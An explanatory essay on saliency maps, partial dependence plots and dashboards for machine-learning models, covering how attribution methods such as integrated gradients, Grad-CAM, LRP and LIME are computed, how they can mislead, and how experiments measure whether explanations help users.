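# Saliency maps, partial dependence plots and interactive dashboards: what they show, how they mislead, and whether they help users

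## What these visual explanations are and what it means for one to help

Visual explanations in machine learning are pictures and interactive displays that describe how a trained model turns its inputs into predictions. The most familiar are saliency maps, partial dependence plots and dashboards. Data scientists use them to check a model, and designers of decision software show them to doctors, loan officers and others who must decide whether to act on a model's output. Researchers study whether these displays describe the model correctly and whether seeing them helps people do anything better, and success at one does not guarantee success at the other.

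A machine-learning model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer adjusts the parameters until the formula's outputs fit a large set of past cases. Practitioners call the inputs features and the outputs predictions.

A model that scores loan applications might use the features that *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) lists as typical of a credit score: the average age of a person's accounts, their debt ratio, and their number of late payments. A higher score should mean that the person is more likely to repay. Some credit models are simple enough to have one weight per feature, and an analyst can read those weights directly.

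An image classifier, whose features are the colour values of thousands of pixels, is much harder to read. As Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) describe in *SmoothGrad*, the network usually computes a score $S_c(x)$ for each class $c$ given an image $x$, and the class with the highest score becomes the prediction. Given a photograph of a gazelle, the network should score "gazelle" highest. Such a network can have millions of parameters, and an engineer could not learn why "gazelle" scored highest by reading them.

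### What each tool shows

A saliency map is an overlay that marks how much each part of an input contributed to the model's output. On the gazelle photograph, it might be a wash of colour, strongest on the horns and face. Each colour represents an attribution, the share of the prediction that the method assigns to that pixel or region. Many methods derive attributions from gradients, the rates at which the score changes when a pixel changes slightly. A user looks at the map to find out which parts of this one input counted, but it doesn't show how the model used them, as Müller (2024) points out in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*. If the horns are highlighted, the viewer still doesn't know whether their shape, their colour or their contrast with the sky mattered.

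A partial dependence plot is a curve that shows how a model's predictions vary, on average, with one feature. For the loan model, the horizontal axis could show the debt ratio. The height of the curve at each ratio would then be the predicted probability of repayment, averaged over all applicants in the data with everyone's debt ratio set to that value. If the curve falls from 92 percent at a low debt ratio to 75 percent at a high one, an analyst can see the direction and size of the change. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, call this average relationship between a feature and the predictions a feature effect.

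A dashboard links several explanations on one screen and lets the user edit inputs, select groups of cases and compare outputs. People use it to find out what happens if they change something. A loan officer might open a rejected application, change the number of late payments from three to one and see whether the prediction crosses the approval line. She might then select all applicants under 25 and compare their predictions with everyone else's.

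All of these tools are post hoc, meaning people apply them to a model after training it. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) contrasts them with intrinsic methods, which are models, such as linear ones, that people can interpret without an extra step. According to Lipton, post hoc tools are attractive because they provide an explanation without sacrificing predictive performance. However, the explanation often doesn't show how the model actually works.

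Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation gives the reasons for a specific decision, such as a rejected loan, the example used in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017). A global explanation describes general patterns in the model's behaviour. Saliency maps are local, sometimes extremely so. Lipton warns that the map may look very different after a change to a single pixel. Partial dependence plots are global, but a related plot, the individual conditional expectation curve, is local because it traces the predictions for one case. A dashboard can include both local and global explanations.

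Whatever their scope, these tools describe the model, which may be a poor guide to the world. Lipton retells a case from Caruana and colleagues, whose model predicted a *lower* risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma. Those patients did die less often in the data, because doctors had treated them more aggressively. A plot showing lower predicted risk for patients with asthma would describe that model accurately. But a hospital that took the plot for medical fact and gave those patients lower priority would be withdrawing the treatment that had kept them alive.

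### Faithfulness, plausibility and benefit

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. Earlier work had often conflated the two. Benefit to the user is a third property, and an explanation can have any one of the three without the others.

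A map can be faithful to the network and still be useless to a viewer. Raw gradient maps of image classifiers tend to look like static, with bright specks scattered over both the animal and the background. Smilkov and colleagues allow that the specks might be accurate and that the network might really depend on those pixels. They lean towards another explanation, without proving it, that the gradient fluctuates at tiny scales for no meaningful reason. But if the specks are accurate, the map is faithful and a viewer can do nothing with it. The complete list of a network's parameters is a clearer example. Together with the network's layout, it specifies the computation exactly, but no one can read it.

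A saliency map can look convincing without showing anything about the classifier. A program that found the largest animal in any photograph and coloured it red, without using the classifier at all, would seem to explain the gazelle picture very well. The map would be the same if the classifier had relied on the savannah grass instead of the gazelle, or if all its parameters had been replaced with random numbers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) treats that last case as disqualifying, because a method whose output stays the same when the weights are random explains nothing about the model.

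In the third case, Jacovi and Goldberg invent a system that labels text and shows a heat map over the words. The map highlights random content words when the label is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the maps full of content words more persuasive, so they trust the system more often when it is right and perform better. The map helps them by signaling when the label is wrong, but it is presented as an account of the model's reasons, and the highlighted words had nothing to do with the model's decision.

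So nobody can establish that a map is faithful just by finding it sensible. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a person who could judge whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Better user performance doesn't establish faithfulness either, as the punctuation case demonstrates. Researchers have to test it on the model itself, for instance by deleting the highlighted parts of an input and checking whether the prediction changes. Even these tests are proxies, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), and they rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to grade faithfulness by degree, for particular models, tasks and inputs, since every explanation simplifies and some counterexample will always turn up.

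Researchers disagree about whether an unfaithful explanation is acceptable when it helps people. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, value explanations by how much they improve decisions, and regard faithfulness as neither necessary nor sufficient for improving human understanding. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome when a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the explanation for the model's reasoning. The answer seems to depend on what the explanation is for. The punctuation map would help a reader who only wants to know when to be suspicious, but it would lead an engineer trying to repair the system to investigate the wrong words.

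### Outcomes that can be measured

"Benefit" is too loose a word to put in an experiment, so researchers measure particular things that people do.

One is predicting the model. In what Doshi-Velez and Kim call forward simulation, a participant sees an input and an explanation and states what the model will output, whether or not that output is true. How well people manage this on new inputs is the model's simulatability. (Lipton uses the same word more strictly, for a model small enough that a person could work through every step of its calculation.)

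Helping can also mean showing users a model's faults, such as a classifier's reliance on a photographer's watermark to recognise horses. Experimenters often plant the fault themselves so that they know the right answer. In nearly a quarter of the 68 saliency-map experiments that Müller reviewed, the researchers deliberately manipulated the model or its data.

An explanation can also help by improving the person's own decisions, such as whether a radiologist finds the tumour or a loan officer approves the people who go on to repay. Müller separates tasks about the image, which test this kind of decision, from tasks about the AI. The difference matters because a participant may learn to predict that a classifier will call a certain husky a wolf without getting better at telling huskies from wolves. Müller found that just over half of the experiments set tasks only about the AI, so their scores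 do not directly show whether anyone would make better decisions.

The last outcome is rejecting the model's errors. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, define overreliance as accepting incorrect advice and underreliance as rejecting correct advice. Overall accuracy can hide both. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Anna accepts every answer. Ben rejects 10 of the 20 wrong answers, but also 10 of the 80 right ones. Both score 80, but Ben is the better safeguard if the mistakes are the dangerous cases, because he accepts only half of them.

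A participant who ends up with the same wrong answer as the model may have followed the model, or may have believed that answer all along. For this reason, 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis examined used a sequential design, in which people typically give an answer, then see the model's advice, then revise if they wish. Researchers can then count how often people who started out wrong switch to correct advice, and how often people who started out right keep their answer despite bad advice.

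What people report about an explanation is a separate measure from how well they perform with it. Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, describe trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to another party's actions, and explanation satisfaction as feeling that one understands the system and being pleased with the explanation. Researchers measure both with questionnaires. These reports are worth knowing because people may refuse to use a tool they distrust. But Raees and Papangelis note that a user can put great trust in a system simply because it agrees with her. When both are wrong in the same way, that trust makes her less likely to notice the error. In the literature on saliency maps, Müller found some studies in which users' trust rose but their performance did not.

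### Separating the explanation from the prediction

Even with a sound outcome measure, an experiment can credit the explanation with work that the prediction did. Suppose that people deciding loan applications on their own get 70 percent right. A second group, which also sees the model's prediction, gets 80 percent. A third group sees the prediction with a saliency display over the application form and gets 81 percent. (The scores are invented.)

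| What the person sees | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| The application only | 70% |
| The application and the model's prediction | 80% |
| The application, the prediction and an explanation | 81% |

A company selling the display could truthfully report that people with "explainable AI" beat unaided people by 11 points, but ten of those points came with the prediction alone. The group at 80 percent, the AI-only control, saw the prediction without the explanation, and the group at 81 percent saw both. Only the comparison between these two groups isolates the explanation's effect, which here is one point.

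Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish human, AI-assisted and XAI-assisted (explainable AI) performance. Like Haag, they analyse the comparison with unaided people separately from the comparison with people who have AI without explanations. The first comparison is still useful because it helps an organisation decide whether to adopt the AI and its explanations together. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) therefore argues for measuring explanations against both baselines.

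Guo and colleagues turn the isolating comparison into a definition. Let $B$ be the average score of people who see the prediction and the explanation, and $B_{\neg E}$ the average score of people who see everything except the explanation. The behavioural value of the explanation is

$$\Delta = B - B_{\neg E}.$$

In the loan example, the display's value is 0.81 − 0.80 = 0.01. The value can be negative if the display persuades people to accept bad predictions or distracts them from the form. The score can also be something other than plain accuracy. A bank that loses more on a default than it earns on a good loan can count approving a loan that defaults as a worse mistake than rejecting a good one, and this weighting may change the display's value.

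A proof in the same paper shows that an explanation adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who knows how inputs, predictions and outcomes are related, because the software computes it from the input and the prediction, which the user already has. Any positive value must therefore come from helping real people use information they had but were overlooking, for example by drawing a tired loan officer's eye to a late payment. If people already use nearly everything on the form, even a perfect display can help only a little.

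The one-point difference may also be due to chance. With 200 people in each group, each deciding a single application, the standard error of the difference between 80 and 81 percent is about four points, so a repeat of the experiment could easily find that the group with the explanation did worse. Random assignment also matters, because without it the people who got the display might already have been more careful.

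When the task is about the model, such as predicting a classifier's next output, participants need some familiarity with the model. A fair control group therefore sees the same example images and past predictions as the other groups, but no saliency maps. Experiments that only compare different kinds of saliency map can rank them but cannot show that any is better than no map. Of the 68 experiments in Müller's review, 47 included a no-explanation condition for comparison.

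## How saliency maps are computed

Saliency methods compute attributions in different ways. Gradient methods use the gradients of an output, usually the score of one class. Relevance methods divide the score among the inputs, and perturbation methods cover parts of the input and run the network again.

A model with a single input shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose that a lender scores applicants by the age of their accounts, $x$, measured in decades:

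$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

ReLU (rectified linear unit) keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Image networks contain many ReLUs. Suppose a model gives an applicant with $x$ decades of history a score of $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$. The score rises steadily from 0 for an applicant with no history to 1 for an applicant with ten years, and then stays at 1. An applicant with 20 years of history has $x = 2$ and therefore also scores 1. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses this function to show that a method can give no credit to an input that clearly matters.

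### Plain gradients

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, begin with a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. The size of a pixel's weight then tells you how important the pixel is. A deep network isn't linear, but very close to a particular image $I_0$ a linear formula approximates it:

$$S_c(I) \approx w^T I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

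The weights $w$ are the gradients of the class score. Backpropagation computes them all in one backward pass through the network, applying the chain rule layer by layer from the score to the pixels. A colour pixel has three gradients, one each for red, green and blue, and Simonyan and colleagues keep the largest absolute value.

The resulting map shows which pixels would need the smallest change to move the score. For the lender's applicant, the gradient is 0 because the score is flat at $x = 2$, and one more year of history would not change it. But the applicant's whole score depends on having a history at all, which the gradient does not show.

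### Guided backpropagation

Guided backpropagation changes the rule for passing a signal back through a ReLU. In ordinary backpropagation, the signal passes if the ReLU was on for this image, meaning that its input $z$ was positive. An earlier method, the deconvolutional network, passes the signal only if the signal itself is positive. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, require both:

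$$R_{\text{in}} = \mathbf{1}[z > 0]\cdot\mathbf{1}[R_{\text{out}} > 0]\cdot R_{\text{out}}$$

Here $R_{\text{out}}$ is the signal arriving from the layer above and $R_{\text{in}}$ is the signal passed to the layer below. The extra condition discards signals from units that lower the activation under study. This makes the maps much sharper, and Kares and colleagues describe them as mostly highlighting the edges of important features.

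Springenberg and colleagues point out that the result is no longer a true gradient. It shows which pixels feed the score through paths where the signal stays positive at every ReLU, which few users would think to ask about. In the lender's model, the method gives 0 for every $x$, even at five years of history, where the true gradient is 1. The minus sign in the formula makes the signal reaching the ReLU negative, so the rule sets it to zero. Sundararajan and colleagues give a similar example with two inputs, in which the output falls steadily as one input rises, yet the method assigns that input zero.

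The method also has trouble telling classes apart. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) applied it to a photograph of a cat and a dog and got nearly the same map for each animal. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) found that the method's maps barely change when the network's parameters are randomized.

### SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad keeps the true gradient but averages it over many slightly altered copies of the input. The user adds random noise to the image, computes a gradient map, repeats this $n$ times and takes the mean:

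$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M_c(x + g_i), \qquad g_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

To illustrate their suspicion about noisy gradients, Smilkov and colleagues gradually changed a photograph into a copy that people could not tell from the original, and tracked the gradients of one pixel. The network classified every intermediate image correctly, but the gradients fluctuated sharply. Averaging the gradients over several noisy copies of an image should give a steadier result. In their experiments, noise of 10 to 20 percent of the pixel range gave the best-looking maps, and using more than 50 copies made little difference.

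What SmoothGrad measures depends partly on the noise level. If the noise added for the lender's applicant has a standard deviation of 1, the altered values scatter around 2. The gradient is 1 for values below 1 and 0 for values above it, so the average gradient equals the share of values below 1, which is about 0.16. With a standard deviation of 0.1, almost no values would fall below 1, and the average would be practically 0.

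Developers can also get cleaner maps by changing how they train the network. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) used adversarial training, which trains the network on images altered to mislead it. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, a measure of how tightly the plain gradient map concentrates on a few pixels rose from 0.49 to 0.68, but accuracy on ordinary images fell from 90.9 to 80.5 percent. The cleaner map describes a different, less accurate network, so it doesn't show whether the specks in the original map were real.

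### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues designed integrated gradients to solve the problem of the flat score. The user picks a baseline $x'$ that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image, and moves from it to the actual input in a straight line. The method averages the gradient along the way and multiplies it by the distance each input has travelled:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

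In the lender's model, with no history as the baseline, the path runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1.

For the same applicant and the same model, the gradient is 0, SmoothGrad gives 0.16 and integrated gradients gives 1. All three values are correct, but they measure different things. The gradient shows whether a little more history would help the applicant. SmoothGrad gives the average effect of a small change for applicants whose histories scatter around 20 years. Integrated gradients shows how much better the applicant scores than somebody with no history. If the applicant asked "why did I score so well?" and the lender answered with the gradient, the lender would be telling them that their account history had nothing to do with it.

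The attributions from integrated gradients add up to the difference between the model's score at the input and its score at the baseline, a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness gives meaning to the size and sign of an attribution. It let Sundararajan and colleagues report, for example, that in a model that predicts whether a molecule is active against a target, pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46 percent of the score and all other pairs −3 percent. Developers can also use completeness to check their calculations, because software only approximates the integral by adding up gradients at separate points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually approximated the integral to within 5 percent, and they advise developers to add more if the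 total is off.

However, the attribution depends on the chosen baseline. The lender's applicant gets an attribution of 0 when compared with somebody who has ten years of history, because both score 1. For images, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that scores near zero and contains no signal of its own.

Integrated gradients also depends on the choice of a straight path from the baseline to the input. For example, a model might output the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input because it is the smaller one all along the path. The Shapley–Shubik method switches the inputs on one at a time and averages over both orders, which gives each input half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that preferring one result is somewhat subjective, but they prove that the straight path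 is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs equally. However, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that such proofs fix the kind of method and the path in advance, so integrated gradients still rests on assumptions.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM works with the network's internal layers instead of the image's pixels. A convolutional network, the standard design for images before transformers, computes grids of numbers called feature maps, each of which records where in the image a learned pattern occurs. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains that deeper feature maps are coarser but tend to carry more information about the class. Grad-CAM therefore typically uses the last convolutional layer.

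The method first gives each feature map $A^k$ a weight, by averaging the gradient of the class score $y^c$ over all $Z$ cells of the grid:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

It then adds the feature maps together using these weights and sets negative totals to zero:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Suppose for the class "gazelle", a feature map that responds to curved horns has a weight of 0.5 and one that responds to wheels has a weight of −0.3. A cell with a horn value of 4 and a wheel value of 1 gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.7. A cell with a horn value of 0 and a wheel value of 5 gets −1.5, which the ReLU turns into 0. Selvaraju and colleagues added the ReLU to keep only evidence in favour of the class. Without the ReLU, the maps sometimes highlighted other objects too.

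In the networks Selvaraju and colleagues used, the result was a grid of 14 by 14 cells, which software enlarges to the size of the photograph. It shows roughly where the patterns that raise the class's score are. Unlike guided backpropagation, the method gave clearly different maps for the cat and the dog. But a coarse patch over the cat doesn't show why the network chose "tiger cat" over other cats. To add detail, they multiplied the enlarged grid by the guided backpropagation map, which brought out the stripes and pointed ears. This combination, Guided Grad-CAM, gets its fine detail from guided backpropagation and shares that method's weaknesses.

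### Layer-wise relevance propagation

In a linear model, input $i$ adds exactly $w_i x_i$ to the output, so anyone can read off its contribution. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* presents layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, as an extension of this idea to deep networks. LRP starts with the score and hands it back layer by layer. Each unit $j$ splits its relevance $R_j$ among the units below it, in proportion to what each contributed:

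$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} R_j$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is the amount that unit $i$ added to unit $j$ when the network processed the image. If a unit has a relevance of 0.9 and its two inputs added 2 and 1, the inputs receive relevances of 0.6 and 0.3. The relevances in every layer add up to the score.

This rule produces very large shares when contributions nearly cancel. Contributions of 5 and −4.9 sum to 0.1, so one unit of relevance would be split into shares of 50 and −49. Many versions of LRP therefore add a small number to the denominator. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* adds 1 in the final layer of its network, which would shrink the two shares to about 4.5 and −4.5. This makes the map more stable, but the shares no longer add up to the full unit of relevance.

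LRP also depends on how engineers happened to build the network. Sundararajan and colleagues compare two small networks:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2))$$

$$g = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2))$$

The networks $f$ and $g$ give the same output for every input. At $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 1$, both output 1. LRP assigns 1.5 and −0.5 to the two inputs of $f$, but 2 and −1 to those of $g$. Integrated gradients assigns 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this difference a defect of LRP, since training could have produced either network. It might not bother an engineer who wants to study a network's internal structure, but it would probably bother a loan applicant who wants to know how their debts affected the score.

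### Occlusion and LIME

Perturbation methods need only the network's inputs and outputs. To make an occlusion map, *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) slides a grey square across the image and records the probability of the correct class at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian and a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped when the square covered the dog's face. If the ball was still visible, the network predicted "tennis ball" instead.

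Occlusion measures how much the score falls when a patch of the image is replaced with grey. The choice of replacement matters as much as the choice of baseline does in integrated gradients. Replacing the lender's 20 years with 0 lowers the score by 1, whereas replacing them with 15 years doesn't lower it. A grey square may also lower the score simply because the training images didn't contain any. Covering one patch at a time can miss evidence that appears twice. If either horn is enough for the network to recognise a gazelle, covering just one doesn't change the score, so both horns get zero.

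LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) covers several regions at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proceed as follows:

1. Divide the image into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Make many copies of the image, each with a random set of superpixels greyed out, and record the network's score for each copy.
3. Give more weight to copies that are closer to the original.
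4. Fit a linear model that predicts the score from which superpixels are visible, using only a limited number of them.

The fit minimises the weighted squared error

$$\sum_{z,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - w\cdot z'\big)^2$$

where $z$ is an altered image, $z'$ is a list of ones and zeros marking the visible superpixels, and $\pi_x(z)$ is the weight for closeness. The fitted $w$ are the attributions. They answer the question "which regions best predict the score when I randomly hide parts of this image?" In the gazelle example, LIME also tries copies with both horns hidden. If all four combinations count equally, and the linear model may have a constant term, each horn gets 0.5 instead of zero.

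LIME samples only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations of visible and hidden superpixels. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) used LIME's default settings of 50 superpixels and 1,000 copies, although 50 superpixels allow about a million billion combinations. The division into superpixels also limits what a user can find out. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) notes that the regression uses only the list of visible superpixels, not the image itself, so two details inside one superpixel always receive the same colour. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No set of visible and hidden superpixels could explain that label, because the tone covers the whole image. They suggest measuring how well the linear model fits and showing the result to the user.

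### Transformers and text

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models and many image classifiers, split their input into tokens, which are pieces of words or small patches of an image. In each layer, a mechanism called attention determines how much every token draws on every other token. A map of one layer's attention values therefore shows only one step of the computation.

Attention rollout combines all the layers. In the version that *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) describes, the method averages the attention values in layer $\ell$ to get a matrix $\bar{A}^{(\ell)}$ and mixes it with the identity matrix $I$, which represents the part of each token that skips the attention step:

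$$\hat{A}^{(\ell)} = 0.5\,\bar{A}^{(\ell)} + 0.5\,I$$

It then multiplies the matrices of successive layers. If the token that the classifier reads has a weight of 0.4 on patch A, and patch A has a weight of 0.5 on patch B one layer earlier, that route adds 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to patch B's total.

Rollout's formula gives these skip connections a fixed share of one half, whatever the network does, although *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) says that rollout ignores them. The paper also objects that rollout ignores the network's non-linear steps. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats the result as a description of how attention spreads information, not of the network's exact internal states. Rollout also produces the same map whichever class the user asks about. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) produces a separate map for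 each class by passing relevance back from that class, much as LRP does. Researchers have since written LRP rules for each type of layer in a language model. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early versions skipped the feed-forward blocks between the attention steps.

For text, the map colours words instead of pixels. A network represents each word as a list of numbers, so an analyst can compute integrated gradients for those numbers and sum them for each word. Sundararajan and colleagues did this, with a list of zeros as the baseline, for a model that predicts what type of answer a question calls for. The words "how many" counted towards a numeric answer, as they should, but the model had also learned to treat the name "Charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question.

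For text, LIME deletes words instead of greying out image patches. Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on a classifier that separated posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94 percent accuracy. LIME highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class.

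### From numbers to a picture

The way attributions are converted into colours can change the picture completely, even when the model stays the same. The table shows invented gradients for four pixels, prepared for display in four ways. A brightness of 0 means black, and in the capped rows, every value above 10 counts as 10.

| | Pixel A | Pixel B | Pixel C | Pixel D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | −8 | 4 | 6 | 100 |
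| Brightness of the pixel | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Gradient divided by the largest value | −0.08 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 1 |
| Absolute value, capped | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Positive values only, capped | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Gradient times brightness, divided by the largest value | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |

Without a cap, pixel D stretches the colour scale so far that the other three pixels almost disappear. Smilkov and colleagues found that a few extreme pixels could leave a map nearly black, and they recommend capping values at the 99th percentile. Capping makes the rest of the map visible but hides that pixel D's gradient was more than ten times as large as any other.

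Taking absolute values makes pixel A one of the brightest in the map, although brightening that pixel in the image would lower the score. Discarding the sign can be reasonable. Smilkov and colleagues point out that a dark ball on a light background and a light ball on a dark one produce gradients of opposite sign, and a viewer looking for the ball doesn't need that distinction. In other cases the sign is informative. When Sundararajan and colleagues explained a model that grades eye disease, the rims of the lesions received positive attributions and their interiors negative ones, a difference that absolute values would have hidden. This pattern suggested that the network was using the boundary of the lesions.

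Multiplying the gradient by the input removes pixel C from the map because the pixel is black. Smilkov and colleagues note that such a map could never highlight a black ball on a white background, however well the classifier recognised it. Integrated gradients with a black baseline also gives black pixels no attribution, because they are the same as the baseline. Multiplication can copy edges from the photograph into the map, making it look sharper than the underlying gradients. The argument for multiplying is that in a linear model the product is each pixel's actual contribution to the score.

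Most software also rescales each map to its own maximum, so a pixel with a tiny influence in one image can look as red as one with a huge influence in another. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that rescaling hides properties of some methods, such as what the values in integrated gradients add up to.

Enlarging a Grad-CAM map to the size of the photograph adds detail that the method did not compute. A 14 by 14 grid has 196 values and a 224 by 224 photograph has 50,176 pixels, so software fills in the rest by blending neighbouring cells. Between a cell with a value of 1 and a neighbour with a value of 0, the colour fades smoothly from red to blue. If the red happens to stop at the edge of the gazelle's ear, the viewer may think that the network traced the ear, even though the blending put the boundary there.

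### Why this class, or why this class and not that one

Even when the method and display are fixed, it can be unclear what a saliency map explains. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, classify the questions a map can address in two ways. A question can be pointwise ("why husky?") or contrastive ("why husky and not shih-tzu?"). It can also concern a single class, as in those examples, or a group of classes, as in "why dog?" or "why car and not truck?" They classify the usual forms of Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients as pointwise, single-class methods.

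A saliency map can correctly highlight different features depending on whether the analyst explains one class's score or the difference between two classes' scores. Suppose a visible snout adds 5 points to both the husky and shih-tzu scores, while blue eyes add 2 points to the husky score and nothing to the shih-tzu score. A map for "why husky?" is brightest on the snout. A map for "why husky and not shih-tzu?", which explains the difference between the scores, highlights only the eyes, because the snout contributes 5 − 5 = 0 and the eyes contribute 2.

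A programmer can even switch between the questions without meaning to. Many classifiers convert their raw scores $S_k$ into probabilities $P_k$ that add up to 1, and the gradient of the logarithm of a class's probability is

$$\frac{\partial \log P_c}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x} - \sum_k P_k \frac{\partial S_k}{\partial x}$$

The second term subtracts each pixel's effect on the scores of all the classes, weighted by their probabilities. So a map of the raw score shows which pixels affect the husky score, while a map of the log-probability shows which pixels affect it relative to the scores of the classes with high probabilities. Simonyan and colleagues used raw scores when they generated typical images of a class, because a program can raise a class's probability just by lowering the scores of the other classes.

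Elisha and colleagues argue that users often want comparisons, and that they may misread a map if nobody tells them what it is meant to explain. Highlighted fur may help to distinguish a husky from a shih-tzu but not a dog from a cat. If the map is labeled only "husky", a viewer can't tell which distinction the fur supports.

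## Saliency maps that do not depend on the model's parameters

A saliency map can help a user understand a classifier only if the map depends on what the classifier learned. Adebayo and colleagues tested for this dependence by replacing a network's learned parameters with random values and recomputing its saliency maps, and they found that some of the sharpest-looking maps barely changed.

Adebayo and colleagues compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that marks where brightness changes sharply. An edge detector needs only the photograph, so it would trace the horns, ears and legs in the gazelle picture without any classifier. They found that edge images can look strikingly like saliency maps, and they warn of confirmation bias. A viewer who expects the network to rely on the horns will see outlined horns and take them as proof that it does.

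### Two ways to destroy what a network learned

The parameter randomisation test replaces trained parameters with random numbers, recomputes the map for the same image and compares the new map with the original. Adebayo and colleagues ran two versions. The cascading version starts with the layer that produces the class scores and works back towards the input, randomising one more layer at each step. It shows how much of the network must be randomised before the map changes. The layer-by-layer version randomises a single layer and leaves the others trained, which shows how much the map depends on that layer.

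The label randomisation test shuffles the training labels instead, so that a picture of a 7 might be labelled 2. The experimenters train a network on these labels until it reproduces more than 95 percent of them. It can do this only by memorising the images, and on new images it does no better than guessing. A network trained on the true labels learns a real relationship between images and labels. If the two networks' maps look alike, the maps can't be showing that relationship.

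The experimenters randomised Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet photographs, in 17 steps. They also used small networks, with and without convolutions, trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), and a network that estimates children's ages from X-rays of their bones. They ran the label test on the digits and clothing.

The researchers compared maps by eye and with four scores. Spearman rank correlation ranks each map's pixels by attribution and measures how well the two rankings agree. They computed it once with signed attributions and once with absolute values, which gave two of the scores. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness and pattern in small windows of the two maps, and the fourth score compares the directions of their edges. To calibrate the scores, they compared random noise with the gradient maps of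 50 photographs, and all four scores averaged within 0.002 of zero.

### Which methods changed and which did not

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed as the layers became random. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed.

An earlier version of the paper overstated the failure by reporting that guided backpropagation maps did not change at all, even for a completely random network. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, got different maps and confirmed a bug in the original code. In their correction, Adebayo and colleagues write that the maps still do not depend on the parameters of the higher layers but become distorted when the lower layers are random. The map from a fully random network still looks very much like the photograph, and they say that their overall findings stand.

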